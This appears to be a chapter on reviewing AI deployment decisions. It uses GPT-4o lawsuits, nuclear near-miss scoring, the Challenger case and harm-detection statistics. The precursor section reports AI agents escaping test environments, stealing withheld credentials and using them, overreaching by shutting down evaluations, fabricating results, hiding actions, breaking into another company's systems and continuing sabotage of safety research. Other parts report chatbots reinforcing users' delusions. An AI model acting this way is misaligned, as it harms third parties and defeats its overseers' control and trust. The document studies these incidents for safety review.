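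More suits followed in November, including one by the family of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23. According to *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a survey of such cases by the law firm McGuireWoods, the family blames his mental illness and death on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o. They object to the model itself, so the rollback does not address their complaint.

Nelson's parents similarly say that ChatGPT refused to discuss recreational drug use with their son until OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and then began to advise him on it. They allege that in May 2025 it suggested a dangerous combination of drugs without warning him that the mixture could kill him. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports OpenAI's reply that the conversations took place on a version that is no longer available and that it has since strengthened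 its safeguards.

Other plaintiffs survived, including Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder. He says that weeks of conversation with GPT-4o in 2025 turned a manic episode into a delusion and ended in a suicide attempt. He also says that he had repeatedly told the chatbot about his medication for the disorder, and that it still agreed when he claimed to be Jesus Christ (Reuters, *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'*, 2026).

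These harms took time to develop, but warning signs may have been in OpenAI's records much earlier. Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times from January 2024 until her death, and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. If so, some of the delay in recognizing the harms came from how little OpenAI did with the messages it held. Monitoring messages also has drawbacks, since people may stop confiding in a chatbot that can report them, and false alarms can send police to someone's home.

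On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about users in distress. The company said it had learned over time that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, because parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. A reviewer would want to know when OpenAI learned this, because a developer that knew in spring 2025 had much less excuse for testing mainly short conversations.

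### How many users were in crisis?

OpenAI gave its first public estimates on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Earlier that month, the company had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would put about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people may be in more than one group.

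These figures depend on how OpenAI defined and detected each sign, and small errors matter when the signs are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 800,000 false alarms among 800 million users, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

The estimates also cannot show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises. About one in twenty American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in danger. But at that scale, even a small fault could harm many people. If a model's answers made things worse for one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent, that would be 1,200 people in a week.

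OpenAI could have made a rough count of this kind well before October 2025, because it already had the conversations. If it did make one internally, the date would matter a great deal in judging whether it was right to keep GPT-4o in service.

### Keeping GPT-4o available

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had lost what they regarded as a companion, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

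Keeping GPT-4o in service was a series of decisions, each made with more evidence than the last. From May to early August 2025, GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had no clearly better replacement ready for everyone. The company knew that people relied on the model for personal advice and that its own tests had missed sycophancy. Keeping GPT-4o was reasonable in those months, provided that OpenAI was urgently testing how the model behaved in long and troubled conversations. The public record does not settle whether it was doing so.

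Bringing the model back in August is harder to defend. GPT-5 was available to everyone by then, so withdrawing GPT-4o would not have left users without a model. Still, a sudden withdrawal can hurt people who have grown attached to a model, and many subscribers preferred GPT-4o for writing or conversation. But if attachment is a reason to keep a model, the models that make people most dependent become the hardest to withdraw. OpenAI could have reduced the harm of a sudden withdrawal by announcing an end date and helping users through the change, which would also have limited how long the most attached users remained exposed to it.

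The protest was ambiguous evidence about the risk. Anger at losing a favourite tool does not show that the tool was harmful, but some people said they had lost a partner or their only friend, which was closer to the risk the system card had described a year before.

By late October OpenAI had better evidence. Clinicians had compared several models' answers in difficult conversations. They judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o when users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 42% fewer when they showed emotional reliance, and 52% fewer when they spoke of suicide or self-harm. The conversations were chosen to be hard, so these percentages do not measure how often ordinary users got a bad answer. The clinicians also disagreed about roughly a quarter of the answers. Even so, OpenAI's own measurements now showed that GPT-4o did markedly worse with vulnerable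 people than the updated GPT-5, and the company was offering both.

OpenAI had also acted to reduce the danger. In September it began to pass sensitive conversations to newer models, even when the user had chosen an older one, and it introduced parental controls. Whether it was right to keep GPT-4o in service for those last three and a half months depends on how often this failed, which OpenAI has not published. If the rerouting worked reliably, few people in crisis would have received GPT-4o's answers in that time, and keeping the model for everyone else could have been acceptable. If it often failed, OpenAI should have retired GPT-4o in the autumn, or at least closed it to minors and to anyone who had shown signs of crisis.

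### What nobody has proved

A transcript of what ChatGPT wrote cannot show what the user would have done without it. People who discuss suicide with a chatbot are at higher risk than others before they begin, so a series of deaths among them would occur even if the chatbot had no effect.

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI said that Adam Raine had shown signs of suicide risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards. His parents can accept some of this and still argue that a system which sends a teenager to a helpline and then carries on the conversation has made matters worse.

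Habib's case lacks the feature OpenAI relies on there. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (LBCI, 2026) reports his parents as saying that he had no history of mental illness, and that investigators named long exposure to AI-written philosophical discussion as a contributing factor in his death. But this is the family's account of the investigation. His conversations also ran from January to April 2026, and GPT-4o was available only to subscribers at the start of that period and had been retired by the end. If ChatGPT did contribute to his death, the fault was probably not unique to GPT-4o, and retiring that model did not remove it.

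Nelson's parents offer a before-and-after comparison, which is more informative than a single transcript. But their son was getting older and asking different questions, and OpenAI was changing other parts of ChatGPT. Separating these causes would require testing GPT-4o on his earlier questions and the model it replaced on his later ones. Even if GPT-4o gave clearly worse advice, the test would not show whether he would have found similar advice elsewhere.

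The link between sycophancy and these harms is plausible but unproven. A model that agrees too readily could strengthen a delusion, and Lines's account fits that pattern. But a model can also fail a suicidal user without being sycophantic, for example by losing track of an earlier warning sign. To estimate GPT-4o's effect across all users, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different models, or none, over months. No published study appears to have done this for suicide or psychosis.

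Reviewers can judge OpenAI's decisions without settling any individual case, because they are assessing the chance of harm that OpenAI accepted. Even if GPT-4o were proven to have caused one of these deaths, they would still need to determine whether OpenAI could have foreseen it in time.

### The cases in court

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether GPT-4o was defective or whether OpenAI was careless in releasing it. The main proceeding is in San Francisco, where a judge ordered on 30 January 2026 that the California cases be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. By June there were at least 18. In October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including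 the Habib family's, and expected them to join the others.

In a separate federal case, relatives of a man who killed his mother and himself also blame his conversations with ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reported in April that the case could continue alongside a similar one in state court. The judge ruled only on whether the two cases overlapped too much, not on who was to blame.

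OpenAI also disputes whether product liability law applies to it. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. It argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that OpenAI had again asked for dismissal. An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, left the question open. A judge let the design-defect claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before a ruling on the merits (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

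On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside OpenAI and of assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. The claims include negligence, unfair trade practices, public nuisance and product liability (WGCU, *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI*, 2026). In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

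Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request relies heavily on the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*), so a ruling on it might reveal little about GPT-4o. The court does not appear to have ruled by late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request.

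Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack. According to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, it adds that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. That average is compatible with a small number of teenagers spending hours a day in conversation, and the lawsuits are about their safety.

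The legal claims differ in how directly they address OpenAI's sign-offs. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, which is close to the three-part test. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff can win by showing that a defective product caused harm, even if its maker was careful. The eight states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on whether OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading. OpenAI could lose those cases without any court deciding that it should have kept GPT-4o off the market.

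## Which minor failures should have been read as warnings?

A precursor is a minor failure that shares a cause with a possible serious one. Suppose an AI agent needs disk space and deletes a folder it was told to leave alone, and the folder turns out to hold only temporary files. The agent would have deleted the folder for the same reason if it had held the only copy of a hospital's patient records.

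Minor failures help in judging a decision to deploy because they are more common than serious failures and usually come earlier. A developer that investigates them can learn about a risk before the harm appears. But there are so many that a reviewer can nearly always find one that resembles the eventual harm, as OpenAI did with its testers' unease about GPT-4o. A fair reviewer has to explain why that one deserved more attention than the rest.

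### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, estimates how close minor failures came to disaster. In its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, analysts estimate the chance that an event would have led to core damage, meaning overheating that damages the reactor's fuel.

Analysts start from a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that end in core damage, with a probability for each failure. They then adjust the model to match the event, treating whatever broke as broken but giving equipment that worked its normal chance of failing, because it might not work next time. They add up the probabilities of all the combinations that could still have ended in core damage.

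Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply while one of its two backup generators is out for repair. The other generator starts, and no harm follows. If this generator fails to start 2% of the time, and staff would then have a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the core overheated, the event had a 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% chance of ending in core damage. With both generators available and failing independently, the chance would have been 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.004%, or one-fiftieth as high.

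The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the chance of it leading to core damage was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if the chance was at least one in a thousand. For a fault that went unnoticed for some time, analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage over that period.

One significant precursor was the damage workers found in March 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressurized coolant. The lining was not designed for that, but it did not fail. NRC staff later estimated that the hole and other faults at the plant had together created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown.

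AI developers can't yet do this calculation with any precision because they don't know how often their safeguards fail, but they can still follow its main rule of giving no credit for luck. Replays can give a rough estimate. One of Anthropic's models stopped an attack after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack.

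### Why people count a lucky escape as a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley had participants, including students, NASA staff and contractors, read about a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in every version. In one the mission succeeded, in another a fault ruined it, and in a third the fault occurred but luck saved the spacecraft. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss almost as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and well above the one whose mission failed.

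This is outcome bias again, and here it led people to miss a warning. The third group had learned that the spacecraft had a dangerous fault, which should have lowered their opinion of the manager's preparation.

Near misses also led people to take more risk. In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through weather that might wreck its wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew the rover had already come through such weather unharmed chose to drive, compared with about one in eight of those who didn't. Both groups were told the same odds. A developer's staff could likewise come to trust a model more because an incident ended harmlessly.

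The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen to a whole organization in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and under the original design hot gas should never have damaged them. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. Their tests indicated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it, so they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk.

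From then on, engineers compared new damage with the amount they had already accepted, instead of with the original expectation of no damage. In January 1985, after the coldest launch yet, they found that gas had blown past the first ring. Later that year they found a joint in which the first ring had failed and the second was eroded. Flights continued while engineers worked on a new design. On 28 January 1986, a very cold morning, a joint on Challenger failed and all seven crew members died.

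Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule, and each decision to keep flying had an engineering analysis behind it. This makes the process hard to notice from inside and hard to distinguish from legitimate learning. A reviewer can check whether the organization set its limit before it saw the damage or raised the limit afterwards to fit the damage.

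The evening before the Challenger launch, some engineers argued that cold made the O-rings unsafe. Their case looked weak because they based it only on flights with ring damage, one of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted the undamaged flights, which made the pattern visible. The rings had shown damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above, and on every colder launch.

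### Early signs in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning for its models' break-ins in September 2026. It said it had described milder forms of both in earlier system cards, so it did not consider the break-ins a new kind of misalignment.

Many of the milder cases are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. Staff had observed a few dozen significant incidents while using the model inside the company, nearly all of them with early versions. For example:

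- One early version followed an instruction to escape from a sealed-off test computer and message a researcher. It then posted details of its method on several public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.
- Early versions searched the memory of running programs for login credentials, and in several cases obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.
- When a researcher asked for one evaluation to be stopped, an early version shut down all similar evaluations that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful.

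Anthropic nevertheless called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date. It thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment risk so far, because a more capable model does more damage when it misbehaves. It judged the risk from these incidents "ultimately manageable", but added that such a surprise "sets a concerning precedent". It acknowledged that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. Its automated tests had given little warning because they poorly imitated long sessions on networked computers.

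Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating concerned six routes to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. None of them involved a model attacking an outside company because it kept trying to finish an exercise. The break-ins showed that a fault Anthropic knew about could cause real damage by a route it had not analysed, but they don't show that the rating was wrong for the routes it covered. The NRC's method has the same weakness as Anthropic's analysis, since an event will score too low if the plant model omits the accident it could have led to.

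The faults reappeared in the next generation. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards, and in June Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that the model still sometimes acted recklessly. On a measure of reckless tool use, it did slightly worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, though much better than Sonnet 4.6. When it was blocked from submitting code in one automated audit, it found another employee's access token, noted that using it was "ethically questionable", and used it anyway. In September, Anthropic recalled a business test in which Fable 5 also found reasons to fix prices after calling price-fixing unethical.

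The UK's AI Security Institute tested the June model on transcripts in which it appeared to have already started undermining safety research. The model actively continued in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. The institute was unsure what this implied for real use, where such transcripts might never occur. Anthropic described the coding cases as residual issues of a familiar kind and again rated the alignment risk as low.

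Anthropic responded to the April incidents by adjusting its training several times, adding tests, and urging outside users to keep the model away from settings where a reckless action could do lasting harm. But a reviewer could ask why the incidents did not prompt it to check its hacking exercises. By April it knew that its models would work around barriers and act on the public internet without being asked, and that its tests covered long networked sessions poorly. The exercises were long sessions whose safety depended on a barrier, and Anthropic already had the transcript of the January break-in.

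Confirming that the exercises were cut off from the internet would probably have taken little effort. But each of the few dozen incidents suggested different checks, and this one stands out only in hindsight. Whether Anthropic should have made it depends partly on which other checks it was considering that month, and it does not appear to have published that information.

### METR's 44 incidents

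In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the most capable models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March. It included a catalogue of 44 incidents in which AI agents had clearly acted against a user's intention. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own capability tests and two from companies that wished to remain anonymous. METR found the other 24 by having an AI agent search public documents. It left out incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

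METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. The incidents included escapes from test environments, agents giving themselves extra permissions, invented results and attempts to hide what they had done. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

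Like the NRC's approach, METR's severity scale depends on the defences that remained. It has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stayed within the task's bounds, and in the highest, it resisted an active human investigation. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier, although seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card.

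METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents faced with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It judged that agents inside these companies plausibly could have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively looking.

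The catalogue is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen or which developer has the most. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. A developer that published nothing would have no public incidents. METR also picked its own 18 incidents as the most interesting from a quick review of more than 100 solutions in which it had caught agents cheating. It warned that companies might have had much more severe incidents that they had not reported or noticed. Nobody had noticed Anthropic's January break-in, for example.

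Cheating on a test, which can look trivial, had serious consequences in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They carried out about 17,600 actions there over two and a half days. The models were again trying to do well on a test by cheating, this time with the skill to break into another company's systems. METR then asked AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, including whether the agent would have done something worse in different circumstances.

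### Most warning signs are false alarms

However, cheating is so common that no one could have used it to predict which test would end in a break-in. The same objection applies to precursors in general. If minor failures are countless, a developer can't stop for every one, and a reviewer shouldn't expect it to.

How much weight a sign deserves depends on how often it appears before releases that turn out well. Suppose, in an invented example, that 2% of releases fail seriously. A particular warning sign appears before 80% of the serious failures, but also in 20% of the harmless releases. In 1,000 releases, the numbers would be:

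| | Sign seen | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious failure | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 212 | 788 | 1,000 |

Of the 212 releases with the sign, 16 (about 7.5%) fail seriously. That is nearly four times the usual rate, but about twelve in thirteen releases with the sign do no serious harm.

A 7.5% chance of serious failure is high enough to justify an investigation. Suppose a serious failure causes 1,000 units of harm, and a two-week investigation would find the fault half the time, early enough to fix it before it does much harm. After the sign, the investigation is worth about 0.075 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 38 units. Without the sign, the chance of serious failure is only about 0.5%, and the investigation is worth about 2.5 units. If the investigation uses resources worth 10 units, the developer should investigate the releases that show the sign and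 let the others go ahead.

The same figure does not justify blaming everyone who went ahead. A developer that investigated the sign, found nothing and released the model may have acted well, even if the release was one of the 16. But one that saw the sign and did not investigate is at fault even if its release, like most such releases, turned out fine.

A reviewer who studies only the 20 failures will find the sign in 16 of them and may conclude that anyone could have seen the disaster coming. A fair comparison requires developers to record minor failures the same way for every release, including those that nobody complains about.

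### When to take a minor failure further

Developers can improve on these odds by choosing which failures to investigate. Three features make a minor failure more worrying.

One reason to treat a minor failure as a warning is that the same cause could produce a serious harm. Staff can ask what the model would have done with wider access, a more valuable target or a more vulnerable user. For example, a model that describes an action as questionable and then takes it anyway might also break into a company, because the same habit would lead it to ignore a more important limit. Getting a date wrong is unlikely to have a cause that leads to a break-in. Nobody knows the cause for certain at this stage, so a plausible link to a serious harm should be enough to start an investigation.

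A fault that returns in the next model is also a bad sign, especially after an attempted repair, because the developer has probably not removed its cause. In the invented example, a second sign that was equally informative and independent of the first would raise the chance of serious failure from 7.5% to about 25%. Two reports of the same behaviour from similar tests would raise it by much less, since they partly repeat each other.

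Finally, staff should ask what kept the harm small. Anthropic reported in April that a filter stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from giving a process extra permissions. The model disguised the attempt and tried again, and the filter stopped it a second time. The model's behaviour was worrying, but the safeguard worked. In another incident, an early version posted a user's internal material on a public website and no safeguard stopped it, so the damage depended entirely on what the material contained. METR noted that routine monitoring could catch all 44 of its incidents "if applied", so a developer should count monitoring as protection only where it is running.

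A failure with all three features should delay the next sign-off until the developer has fixed the cause or shown that a safeguard would stop the behaviour wherever it could do serious harm. By June 2026, Claude models' use of credentials they were not supposed to have arguably had all three features. This rule would probably not have blocked the public release of Fable 5, because Anthropic later found that the model's cyber filters would have stopped the three main break-ins. But it would have applied to the hacking exercises, in which the models ran without those filters.

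## How much usage data does it take to see a slow harm?

When no warning signs have appeared after a release, the model may be safe, or too few people may have used it long enough for harm to show. The number of people actually followed limits how much a reviewer can conclude from the absence of warning signs.

Suppose a developer follows n users and none of them comes to harm. If each user's chance of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes that chance 5%:

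(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial of 10,000 people that finds no cases of harm is therefore still consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and 3 in 10,000 of them would be 360,000 people. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need to observe 3 million people and find no cases.

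Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the trial users resemble later users, the harm had time to appear, and someone would have noticed it. If reviewers notice only half of all cases, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. If the harm takes six months to appear and the trial lasted four weeks, 10,000 clean records are no evidence about whether it will occur.

Checking replies one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many of them. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a hypothetical person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply might be kind, plausible and within the rules, while the series makes it harder for the person to consider other views. They don't claim that this happens in every system. A check of a million replies that finds nothing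 wrong puts an upper bound of about 3 in a million on the rate of bad replies, but it doesn't bound the number of users harmed by replies that look acceptable.

### Detecting a doubled rate

Most of the harms that people blame on chatbots also happen to people who have never used one, so a large trial will never be clean. A reviewer has to compare two groups, and the number of people needed in each is roughly:

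n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harm with the old model and p₂ the rate with the new one. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

If a harm affects 1 in 10,000 users of the old model and 2 in 10,000 users of the new one, a reviewer needs about 235,000 people in each group to detect the difference. Groups of that size would typically produce 24 cases and 47. With 10,000 people in each group, the reviewer would typically see one case and two, and would put the difference down to chance.

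| Rate with the old model | Rate with the new model | People needed in each group | Extra people harmed among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 | 785,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million | 12,000 |

Smaller increases are much harder to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

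OpenAI has enough users for any of these comparisons. Even two groups of 16.5 million would be less than 3% of its 1.2 billion users. But it has no reliable record of what happens to its users. Messages and ratings rarely show whether someone lost touch with friends or had a psychotic episode, and a user who comes to harm may stop writing. Researchers can survey people about their lives, but they have to recruit and often pay each participant, so their trials tend to have hundreds of people.

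Studying the people at greatest risk reduces the number of people needed. If all of the harm in the table's first row fell on the heaviest 1% of users, the rate among them would be 1 in 100 with the old model and 2 in 100 with the new one. About 2,300 people in each group would then be enough. There is some evidence that emotional use is concentrated in this way. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. It also followed the usage of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months.

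### When the records end too soon

Slow harms produce censored data, meaning records that end before the harm has had time to appear. At the time of the review, some users have only just started using the model, and others have stopped. A reviewer who counts all of them as unharmed will make the model look safer than it is.

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for this problem, counts each person only for as long as someone observed them. For each period of use, the analyst divides the number harmed, d, by the number still under observation and unharmed at its start, n. The chance of remaining unharmed through k periods is then:

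S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − d_k/n_k)

These invented figures show the difference it can make:

| Months of use | Users observed at the start | Users harmed | Users whose records end | Risk in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10,000 | 5 | 3,995 | 0.05% |
| 4–6 | 6,000 | 12 | 2,988 | 0.2% |
| 7–9 | 3,000 | 15 | 2,985 | 0.5% |

A simple count gives 32 cases among 10,000 users, or 0.32%. The survival calculation gives 0.9995 × 0.998 × 0.995 = 0.9925, so someone who keeps using the model for nine months has a risk of about 0.75%, more than twice the figure from the simple count. The risk per quarter also rises tenfold over the nine months. A developer that reviewed the data after three months would have seen five cases and could not have known that the risk would rise.

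The method assumes that people who leave were at the same risk as people who stay. With chatbots, this could be wrong in either direction. Some users may quit because the chatbot is making them ill, while the most dependent may be the last to leave. A developer can check by contacting a sample of former users, although those who were harmed most will be the hardest to reach.

Updates also make slow harms harder to trace. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, so each version lasted roughly ten weeks, and someone who came to harm after six months had probably used three versions. Some of their messages may also have gone to another model once OpenAI began rerouting sensitive conversations. A developer can record which version wrote each reply, which is enough to trace a harm that soon follows a bad reply, but a harm that builds up over months can't be divided neatly among the versions.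 A reviewer may then have to judge the whole series of updates as one product, which makes it harder to say which sign-off was at fault.

### Which comparisons can establish the cause?

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app for students, shows why a comparison group matters. Loneliness fell over the semester among students who had the app, but it also fell among those who didn't, probably because students were making friends. It fell somewhat more among those with the app. Without the comparison group, the researchers would have credited the app with the entire fall.

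Five designs can provide a comparison:

| Design | What it compares | Main difficulty with slow harms |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | People assigned by lot to different models, or to no AI | The trial has to last as long as the harm takes to develop, and people drop out |
| Group kept on the old model | A random share of users who don't get the new model, and everyone else | The developer has to keep running the old model, faults included |
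| Staggered rollout | Users who have the new model and users still waiting for it | The comparison ends when the last users get the model |
| Before-and-after series | Weekly rates of harm before and after a release | A gradual rise looks much like a seasonal change or a change in who uses the product |
| Case-control study | The past model use of people who came to harm and of similar people who did not | People may have chosen their model for reasons connected to the harm |

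Keeping a group on the old model suits a large developer best. One percent of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people, enough to detect even a 10% rise in a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, provided the developer can find out who was harmed. OpenAI already does this briefly in its A/B tests, but if the comparison lasted a year, the people in the group would miss a year of improvements, and they would suffer more harm than other users if the new model turned out to be safer.

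A staggered rollout avoids this because everyone gets the new model eventually, but the delays between groups have to be at least as long as the harm takes to appear. The April 2025 update rolled out over two days, so comparing early and late recipients could have revealed only harms that appeared within that time.

Case-control studies need far fewer people because they start with people who have already been harmed. In an invented example, researchers find 100 chatbot users who had a psychotic episode and 400 similar users who did not. Forty of the first group and 100 of the second had mainly used model A. The odds of having mainly used it are 40/60 in the first group and 100/300 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2. For a rare harm, the odds ratio is close to the factor by which the model multiplies the risk, if the model is the cause. A study of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting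 a doubled risk. Following users forward would take 470,000 people for the same chance if the episodes affected 1 in 10,000 of them.

However, people who were already becoming unwell might have preferred model A because it was warmer, which would produce the same result. Researchers also need usage records that only the developer holds. Counting the lawsuits over GPT-4o cannot replace such a study, because lawyers selected the cases and there are no controls.

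### What four weeks of ChatGPT use could show

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI and MIT published in March 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to nine groups that used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Each group combined one of three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's own choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

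On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also spent less time with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that holidays or the season caused these changes. People who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way around.

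The March paper also reported differences between the groups, such as less loneliness and dependence with the voice versions than with text. The researchers had adjusted these comparisons for time spent with the chatbot. But people assigned to voice used it for longer, and adjusting for something the assignment changed can create or hide differences. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

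The trial had about 330 people for each way of communicating, enough to detect an average shift of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. It could therefore have found a moderate change in loneliness within four weeks, if the assigned conditions caused one. But it was much too small to detect rare harms. Even if none of the 981 participants had suffered a psychotic episode, the true rate could still have been 3 in 1,000.

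Its participants also used ChatGPT lightly, averaging just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. All of them used GPT-4o, so the trial could not show whether another model would have been safer. Neither OpenAI nor its critics could rely on the trial to show whether months of heavy use were safe or harmful.

Some experimental evidence suggests that certain effects require repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behaviour. This affected whether people said goodbye to the model, one sign of attachment, in a study with repeated conversations but not in a study with a single conversation. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, so other differences between the participants could explain the contrast.

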